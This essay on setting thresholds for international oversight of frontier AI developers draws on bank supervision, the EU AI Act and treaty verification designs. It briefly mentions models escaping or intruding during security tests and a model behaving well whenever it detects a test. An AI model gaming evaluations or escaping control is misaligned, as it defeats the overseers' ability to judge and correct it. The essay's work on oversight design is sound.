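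In the same case, the Court held that the ECB has exclusive competence for the main supervisory tasks at all banks, and that national authorities carry out some of those tasks for smaller banks under the ECB's control. It rejected the bank's claim that national authorities had kept their own powers over smaller banks. The €30 billion threshold therefore divides the work without limiting the ECB's powers. An AI treaty would need to say whether its threshold limits the international body's powers or only divides the work, because a government might otherwise believe it had agreed to international oversight of only its largest developers.

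Landeskreditbank eventually escaped ECB supervision. On 20 May 2019, 12 days after the judgment, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/878* (2019) named it among the institutions outside the EU's main directive on bank supervision. Parliament had approved the text in April, before the Court ruled. The ECB then stopped supervising Landeskreditbank and two other German development banks, as the MFSA's *ECB will directly supervise 117 banks in 2020* reports. Legislators had exempted a group of public banks, something the ECB could not do under its own rules. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could likewise exempt favoured developers by name, though other states would see those exemptions before signing.

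### Scoring the world's largest banks

A fixed threshold in euros covers more banks as the industry grows. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree common standards, instead uses a relative measure to identify global systemically important banks. These are banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system, and national authorities require them to hold extra capital.

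The committee collects data from a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. It uses 13 indicators in five categories: size, connections with other financial firms, services that would be hard to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. The formula for each indicator is:

Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ total for the sample) × 10,000

The result is in basis points (hundredths of a percent), so a bank with 2% of the sample total scores 200. The committee averages the indicators within each category, giving two of the service indicators half the weight of the others. It then caps the services score at 500 and averages the five categories. A bank with a final score of at least 130 counts as systemically important.

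Suppose a bank scores 200 for size. Its three scores for connections are 90, 120 and 150, which average 120. It scores 100 for services and 90 for complexity. Its two cross-border scores are 140 and 180, which average 160. The final score is:

(200 + 120 + 100 + 90 + 160) ÷ 5 = 134

The bank is just above the cut-off, so it has to hold extra capital worth at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk). If it reduced its cross-border business by a quarter and nothing else changed, its score in that category would fall to 120 and its final score to 126, which is below the cut-off.

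Supervisors can still add a bank with a score below 130, but the committee intends this for exceptional cases and expects documented reasons that other supervisors can review. Supervisors must judge how much damage the bank's failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail. The ECB likewise disregarded Landeskreditbank's low risk of insolvency. Under a 2019 EU directive, authorities must also calculate an alternative score that reflects the EU's progress on winding up failed cross-border banks, and consider it when they set the extra capital.

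A relative score adjusts to an industry's growth without amendments. The scores would stay the same if every bank in the sample doubled in size, but also if every bank became much safer. With exactly 75 banks and no cap on services, the scores would add up to 10,000 and average about 133. At least one bank would therefore always be above 130, even if none of them posed any danger. This is not guaranteed in practice, because the real sample can be larger and the cap lowers some scores, but the formula still selects banks for being larger than their rivals.

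The same would happen with AI. Suppose a treaty covered every developer with at least 10% of the world's spending on AI training, and five developers had shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 6% and 4%. The treaty would cover only the three largest, and this would not change if all five spent ten times as much. The developer with 4% would be exempt even if it built the most dangerous model.

A relative test also needs data from every developer. If the developer with 30% were in a state that refused to report, the reported total would be only 70% of the true one. The developer with 6% would then appear to have 8.6%, and one with 7% would reach the 10% threshold without having changed. Banks in the Basel sample report to supervisors who exchange data every year. The United States and China have not agreed to do anything similar for AI, and leaving out either country would inflate the shares of developers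 elsewhere.

### The case for overseeing developers

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan apply the banking approach to AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers because many of the risks depend on more than one model. For example, a foreign government might steal a secret training method that a developer failed to protect, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Rules that apply only to finished models would not cover either risk.

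Models can also be more dangerous in combination. One model might be good at acting on its own but know nothing about biological weapons, while a weaker model from the same company has that knowledge. Hundreds of small models working together may also do things that none could do alone. An overseer that can examine the whole company is more likely to notice these combinations.

Banks are a better precedent than medicines for overseeing AI developers. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something its manufacturer does later. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, and so can a failure at an AI developer that keeps updating its models and running them for customers.

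The paper suggests an illustrative test that would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Drafters could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a training threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a test to need fewer updates than a threshold for models, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their products. They estimate that this group consists of five to ten firms in the United States.

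A spending test also avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous abilities. They would have a reason not to look if finding one brought them under oversight, but a spending test applies whatever they find. Developers covered by the test could then be required to report regularly on new abilities in any model they are training, storing or using, and nobody would need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

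The argument is strongest for risks inside the largest companies, but it assumes that the most dangerous work is expensive. Caputo (2025) points out that the focus on large companies relied on developers continuing to scale up pre-training, and finds growing evidence that the period of such scaling is ending.

### What a spending test misses

Training the distilled model with 8 billion parameters would cost about $1 million, a thousandth of the proposed threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one chip completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the model's 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would take about 500,000 chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, so a company could complete one and still be far below $1 billion if its other costs were modest.

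Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss small developers if dangerous abilities spread widely. They say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, though they would still want special oversight of the largest companies. They also suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. A treaty could pair the spending test with a test of the model itself, but it would then need the measurements that the spending test was meant to avoid.

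A state laboratory, such as a military one, may have a secret budget, free electricity and chips from another ministry, so its accounts could show only a small part of what its work would cost a company. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have valued training compute at average market prices for cloud computing, whatever the developer paid. A treaty could value a state laboratory's chips in the same way, but inspectors would still need to know how many it had. The treaty would also have to say that public bodies count as developers, or governments could move their most sensitive projects out of its scope.

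Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the $1 billion line. A group that spends $1.2 billion could split it among three subsidiaries that spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common-control tests of banking law. They expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. It probably would be obvious at a well-known American developer, but less so at a group with owners in several countries and no duty to publish its accounts.

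A spending test may cover the original developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but not a small group that later removes the model's safeguards or retrains it. An organisation-based treaty would therefore have to impose most of its duties before a model's weights are released.

### Revenue and compute in American state law

American states have combined tests of models with tests of organisations. As of August 2026, three states had laws on frontier developers' safety practices, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators addressed the same subject in SB 315.

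The next table includes SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, because both used spending where the later texts use revenue.

| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training compute for the model worth more than $100 million |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with a separate route for distilled models | More than $100 million spent in total on compute for frontier models |
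| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | More than $500 million in group revenue in the previous year |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in group revenue in the previous year |

SB 53 uses its two tests to create two levels of duties. A company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It must publish information about each new frontier model on release and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer whose group has more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer, and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

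Suppose a company with $3 billion from investors spends $1.5 billion in a year on a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It uses the model only for its own research and has no customers. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to report critical incidents but would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover the company fully from the moment it planned to spend more than $1 billion in the year.

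Revenue measures how much a company sells, so it is a poor guide to a model that the company keeps to itself. A revenue test also takes effect late. If the same company began selling access in March 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. User numbers, which the EU considers when it designates models, are also a poor guide to unreleased models. A model with no outside users can still help its developer build more powerful models, or escape during a test.

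SB 53 partly covers internal use. It requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement applies to established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to the investor-funded company in the example.

A revenue test protects start-ups from paperwork they may struggle to afford, and it is easy to check against company accounts. Those are good reasons for a state legislature to choose it. An international body that worries mainly about unreleased models would do better to base its threshold on spending or compute, and could use revenue to decide how much a covered developer should pay towards oversight.

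Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if each state decides for itself which operations count towards the 10²⁶ threshold, a law may cover a model in one state but not in another. The problem would be worse between countries, because no common court would settle the difference.

### Defining the group

SB 53 adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that share its controlling owner. An international definition could start there and add the missing cases:

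*A developer is any organisation, public or private, that trains AI models, together with every organisation that controls it, that it controls or that shares its controlling owner. Their spending and compute count together, wherever they are. Organisations that train a model jointly count as one developer for that model.*

The last sentence covers partnerships. If two independent companies each put $600 million into one project, neither controls the other, so a test based only on ownership would count their spending separately. The definition would also need to say what control means, because a cloud company may own a minority of a developer's shares and still supply all the developer's chips under a contract that lets it stop a training run.

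A company within the group has to be responsible for the group's compliance. The EU's 2019 directive brought certain parent holding companies under direct supervision because a bank cannot always make the rest of its group comply. A holding company can avoid the approval procedure if, among other conditions, it takes no decisions affecting the group and a subsidiary bank has the authority and means to make the group comply. An AI treaty could similarly require each group to name one company with access to all its models, data centres and safety records.

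A buyer of an AI developer should take on the developer's duties, just as the buyer of a bank can come under supervision. On 11 June 2026, for example, the holding company CREDITAS came under direct ECB supervision after buying control of a Maltese banking group that the ECB already supervised, according to the ECB's *Changes to the list of significant supervised entities from last update* (2026). If a developer sells only a model, the buyer may be too small to meet the spending test, so the treaty would have to make the buyer responsible for the model.

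Size thresholds are harder to apply to groups that operate across borders. The ECB assesses a banking group at its highest level within the participating countries, so it looks at the European part of an American bank and leaves the parent to American supervisors. If an AI treaty did the same and the United States stayed out, an American developer's research office in Finland might count as a small company. Counting the group's worldwide spending would bring the Finnish office under oversight, but inspectors would still have no right to see the models and data centres in the United States.

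## How the European Union decides which models carry systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act already applies written criteria to AI developers outside the EU. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties whether its offices are in Paris or San Francisco. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. If the model carries "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced abilities could cause harm on a large scale, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

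The EU differs from a treaty body in several ways. Its regulations bind companies directly, so no member state has to pass a law first. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Companies can challenge its decisions in EU courts. The Commission can also restrict access to a market of about 450 million people, which gives American and Chinese companies a reason to cooperate even though their governments haven't agreed to the rules.

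The EU's leverage works only on companies that want to sell in Europe. A foreign military laboratory has no European sales to lose, and the AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as carrying systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test: a model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or generate images or video from a written description. A model that passes this test but can do only a narrow range of tasks is not general-purpose. These rules therefore don't apply to a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

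Under Article 51 of the Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is also classified this way if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The AI Act's first criterion, high-impact capabilities, compares a model with the best models of the day, as the Bletchley Declaration does, so the standard rises as models improve. To make the criterion easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

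### Notification and rebuttal

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model crosses the threshold or it knows that the model will. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If a company works out on 1 March that a run starting in May will use 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has to notify by 15 March. It reports the figure to two significant digits and explains how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, in case later training takes the model over it.

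The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and usually has to show, with test results or forecasts of them, that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption because, in its view, a model with good safeguards still carries the risk and the provider has to keep managing it.

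Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission plans to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can see the file and reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider its decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

This procedure compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so it can partly correct for an ageing threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have had a weak case in 2023 and has a much better one in 2026. But the procedure corrects for only one model at a time, and each provider has to assemble the evidence.

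### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises.

| Annex XIII criterion | Number or judgement |
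|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Number, with no cut-off |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size is a number, quality needs judgement |
| Training compute | Number, with no cut-off in the annex itself |
| Types of input and output, such as text or images | Judgement |
| Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Scores are numbers, but their meaning needs judgement |
| Impact on the EU market through the model's reach | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
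| Number of registered end-users | Number, with no cut-off |

Most of the criteria in Annex XIII involve a number, but only market reach has its own cut-off, and reaching it does not settle whether the model carries systemic risk. The annex also doesn't say how to weight the criteria. A bank can calculate its Basel score from published data and see how far it is from the cut-off, but an AI provider cannot do the same. The Commission could designate a model with few users and alarming test results, or one with average results and millions of users. This discretion helps the Commission deal with dangers that the drafters did not foresee, but a government that distrusted the body in charge would probably find such discretion hard to accept.

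The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission as required. In that case the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

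### Counting the operations

The guidelines set rules for counting compute on several points where the treaty proposals differ. Providers may calculate compute from their hardware records or from the formula C = 6ND, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They count every operation equally, whatever its precision. As a general rule, they include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts counts as part of the same model, so splitting a long run in two does not lower the total.

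The compute used to generate training data also counts, even for examples the developer discards. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains it on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the reinforcement learning stage would add the full 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP, bringing the total to about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Providers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, and the training of separate models that score the answers. They can also leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation. This might seem to exempt the small distilled model with 8 billion parameters, whose own training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. But the large model had to write 15 trillion tokens for it, at about two operations per parameter per token:

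2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The operations used to generate the text count towards the small model's total only if the text is private. Counting them brings the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Without them, it is 7.2 × 10²³. The European Commission exempts publicly accessible text because a developer may be unable to tell which public text was written by a model. That is a sensible reason to exempt a company that collects text from the internet, but a company that generated the text itself could also bring its model below the threshold by publishing the text.

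### Models that someone else modifies

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the change counts as significant if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the original carried systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the company has to notify the Commission.

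For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were this large. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. The threshold protects small businesses that adapt a model to their own needs, but a group that removed a model's safeguards with a little extra training would also fall far below it. Scher and colleagues propose limiting further training to 10²³ FLOP, which is 1/120 of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example.

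### A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a company plans a language model and estimates that training will take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model is general-purpose, so the company must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The estimate is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the model is not presumed to carry systemic risk and the company does not have to notify the Commission.

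If the true total is 30% higher than an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The company could therefore make an acceptable estimate before training and still have to notify later, once its records show the true total. It would also have to notify if it used another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on reinforcement learning after release.

Now suppose the total does stay at 8 × 10²⁴. The company releases the model, 12,000 businesses in the EU register to use it, and outside researchers find that it can break into computer networks as well as the best models available. The scientific panel sends the Commission a qualified alert. The compute figure suggests that the model is somewhat behind the frontier, but the test results suggest that it is not, and it has enough business users for the Commission to presume a high impact on the market. The Commission could reasonably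 designate the model.

If the European Commission informs a company on 1 June that its model carries systemic risk, the duties to assess and reduce that risk begin that day, and the company can request a reassessment from 1 December. It might argue by then that newer models are much more capable than its own.

The process is weakest before an alert. On a literal reading of Article 51, a model that matches the capabilities of the most advanced models carries systemic risk regardless of its compute. But until the Commission adopts other measures, the guidelines tie the duty to notify to the compute threshold and the rule on modified models. A company whose model falls outside both may know from its own tests that the model is excellent at hacking and still not have to notify anyone. Designation then depends on the AI Office or the panel noticing the model, which is much more likely after release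 than before. The Commission's power to designate covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, but the Commission needs a source of information about those below the threshold.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could classify models but not enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

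The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than thirty companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*.

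One set of questions concerned safety, security and outside testing. Another went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reported that they included Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties, Mätzler notes, so the classification already makes a practical difference.

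A request for information is an early step that can lead to a formal investigation. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its legal power to evaluate a model does not guarantee quick access, because market access gives it leverage over a company but not over that company's government. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and that an EU official said this could happen again.

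The AI Office has about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few for the risks involved.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because the service had more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. The designation applies to the service and did not settle whether the models behind ChatGPT carry systemic risk under the AI Act, a separate law.

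### Updating the threshold

Legislators set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, and by April 2026 tens of models were on course to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mainly postponed duties for other kinds of AI and left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

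The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adopt a delegated act, a measure that adds to or amends parts of an existing law, when this is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block such a measure, but no single country can opt out of it, whereas states can opt out of new listings under the Stockholm Convention. The procedure is fast by the standards of international law, but its weakness is that the Commission itself decides when a change is necessary.

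A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer models. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the 400-billion-parameter model, even with its reinforcement learning included. The fallback limit for modified models with systemic risk would also rise tenfold, because it is a third of the legal threshold. There is also a case for lowering the threshold, because training keeps getting more efficient. But companies want to know the rules before they commit money to a run that lasts for months, and if the threshold were lowered during training, a run planned at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could end up above it.

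The Commission could ease this conflict by adding criteria, such as a benchmark score that triggers notification regardless of a model's compute. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone. While that work is postponed, compute will continue to determine which providers must notify the Commission.

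### Models that nobody sells

The Act's duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test.

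Andrš argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. The guidelines partly support this, because they count a model as placed on the market if it is used internally in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that runs its European chatbot's safety filter on an unreleased model would probably meet the first condition, and one that uses such a model to screen European job applicants would probably meet the second. It is harder to say whether a model that only helps to design its successor is essential to any current product.

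*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act's scope that would cover internal use, along with the objections to them. Pistillo pays particular attention to the exception for scientific research and development, which a developer could invoke for a model it uses only for AI research. But his employer, Apollo Research, considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of internal models (*Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*, 2025).

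Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development, and that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

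Regnier's condition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if it affected the EU market, but it applies only after something has gone wrong, so it would not help the AI Office examine a dangerous internal model before the model escaped. The text gives the Commission a stronger case when the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, because the guidelines treat training, release and later use as one life cycle and can require notification before training starts. A developer that says it will never sell the model can dispute that it is a provider.

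The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. States drafting an AI treaty could avoid the same dispute by making the first duty apply when training starts, whatever the developer plans to do with the model.

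## How an international body would apply the criteria and who would have the final say

In the EU, the Commission decides which models carry systemic risk, and the Court of Justice can overrule it. No comparable arrangement exists globally, so an AI treaty would have to specify who examines a training run, what evidence counts, and who has the final say when a government objects.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides the violations that an oversight body would look for into unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. The body would have to use the satellite images and sales records described earlier to search for hidden facilities. It could follow a fixed procedure for training runs that states declare.

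### From declaration to release

The table sets out one possible procedure, which combines elements of existing treaties and AI proposals.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The developer's home state | Planned compute, chips, location and purpose | The body treats the run as covered when it learns of it |
| First filter | The body's staff | The declared figures, compared with chip records | The staff use their own estimate |
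| Closer examination | Technical inspectors | Tests, training records and access to the model | The body presumes that the run meets the criterion |
| Provisional coverage | The head of the technical staff | A run above the filter, or a doubtful test result | The body alerts all members, who can stop chip exports |
| Decision | A panel of experts or a council of states | The inspectors' report and the state's reply | Members apply the penalties in the treaty |
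| Challenge | The home state, and perhaps the developer | New tests or a legal argument | The decision stands |
| Release | The body's staff, on request | Repeated clean tests, or a change in the criterion | The run stays under oversight |

Governments would probably accept self-reporting more readily than inspections. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes monitoring methods ranging from self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, to inspections of large data centres, and warns that more intrusive monitoring makes consensus harder. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would require members to report how much advanced hardware they have and where it is, but only to negotiate in good faith about letting independent evaluators in. A government could therefore join and report all its hardware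 without having agreed to any procedure for outside inspection.

The treaty also needs a rule for when the body doesn't reply to a declaration. Suppose 200 runs a year need a closer look and the staff can examine 150. If 30 days' silence counts as approval, 50 runs go ahead unexamined. If silence counts as refusal, 50 developers have to wait because the body is short of staff. A government could cut the body's budget to weaken oversight under the first rule, or to slow its rivals under the second.

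Inspectors would need different levels of access for different tests. Research cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends that private auditors run large numbers of routine tests, using the model as a customer would. For the most serious risks, it recommends public bodies whose staff have security clearances, because they may have to examine the model's internal workings or retrain it.

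Provisional coverage prevents a developer from finishing and releasing a model while the examination continues. The developer might have to keep its records, protect the model against theft and delay release, but could go on training. A complete pause would be safer but much more disruptive. If 181 harmless runs each had to stop for 30 days, their developers would lose a combined total of almost 15 years.

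When the international body decides whether to restrict a model, someone has to bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose argument the same review discusses, wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, although they accept that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions. An inconclusive result would therefore leave a model unrestricted under Righetti's approach but restricted under Miotti and Wasil's. The treaty could reasonably use both approaches, allowing provisional coverage when the evidence is inconclusive but requiring evidence of danger for a long ban.

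When the body releases a model from oversight, it should also be careful not to imply that the model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. Release would mean only that the body no longer had grounds to oversee the model.

### A thousand declared runs

An invented example shows how the filter and the closer examination work together. Member states declare 1,000 training runs in a year, of which 20 are dangerous, though nobody knows which. A compute filter selects 200 runs for testing, 19 of them dangerous and 181 harmless. The test detects 90% of dangerous runs (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones (its false alarm rate):

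Dangerous runs flagged: 19 × 0.9 = 17.1

Harmless runs flagged: 181 × 0.1 = 18.1

The body therefore brings about 35 runs under oversight. It misses about three dangerous runs, because one is below the filter's threshold and the test fails to detect about two more.

About half of the 35 flagged runs are harmless, even though the test is right 90% of the time. Harmless runs are so much more common than dangerous ones that the small share flagged by mistake is about as many runs as the large share of dangerous runs flagged correctly. A government whose developer is on the list could truthfully say that the developer's run is about as likely to be harmless as dangerous. The body would need to have a quick way ready to deal with this objection.

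The next table shows what happens if the body changes the filter setting, assuming that one team can test 25 runs a year. The other filter settings are also invented.

| Filter | Runs tested | Teams needed | Dangerous runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Dangerous runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (passes 14 dangerous, 46 harmless) | 60 | 3 | 12.6 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Original (passes 19 dangerous, 181 harmless) | 200 | 8 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 2.9 |
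| Lower (passes 20 dangerous, 480 harmless) | 500 | 20 | 18 | 48 | 2 |
| No filter | 1,000 | 40 | 18 | 98 | 2 |

If the body raises the filter, it needs five fewer teams and spares about 13 harmless developers, but it misses four or five more dangerous runs. Lowering the filter catches roughly one more dangerous run but requires 12 more teams and produces 30 more false alarms. Removing it finds no more dangerous runs than lowering it, because the lower filter already passes all 20.

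Improving the test could catch as many extra dangerous runs as lowering the filter's threshold. If the test's sensitivity rose from 90% to 95% with the same false alarm rate, the body would catch about one more dangerous run with the original eight teams. Once the filter passes nearly all dangerous runs on for testing, improving the test is therefore likely to be a better use of money than testing more runs.

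Developers of flagged runs will ask for another test. If the body releases runs after one clean result, each year it will release about 16 of the 18 harmless runs but also one or two of the 17 dangerous ones. If it requires two clean results, it will release about 15 harmless runs a year and about one dangerous run every six years. These figures assume the tests are independent. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would probably pass both times, so the second test should use a different method.

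The figures also depend on states declaring every run. If a government hides five dangerous runs, moving the filter will not help the body find them.

### Three answers to who decides

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives most of the power to the United States and China. A state must report any training run above the monitoring threshold before the run starts, and supply all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the two countries must then approve the run in writing at the training site. If a Brazilian university planned such a run, either the American or the Chinese inspector could stop it or demand changes. A technical body could monitor the run and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

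The United States and China are also the first members of the draft's Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to pause a run in its own country. Each could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Brazil would have none of these protections unless it joined the council.

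The draft compensates by letting the two powers check each other independently. The technical body must give both of them everything it learns, and they can add their own intelligence. If the council is deadlocked, any member with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes as a last resort. The council reviews these actions but can condemn one only by consensus. In a serious dispute, the final say would therefore belong to whichever state was willing and able to act.

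Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both leading powers, and that neither would rely on an international agency alone. That is realistic, but the arrangement gives other governments much less reason to trust the result, since their developers would need permission from two foreign competitors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models. The institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and test every model above it during development. Developers would have to convince them that the risk was acceptable. Accredited private firms could check a developer's security and management.

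The proposal is less clear about what happens after an institute finds an unacceptable risk. Its abstract gives the institutes authority to pause development, but its recommendations make states responsible for enforcing a pause. The recommendations include no voting rule for disagreements between institutes. If the British institute thought an American model too dangerous and the American institute did not, the American government would decide what happened to it.

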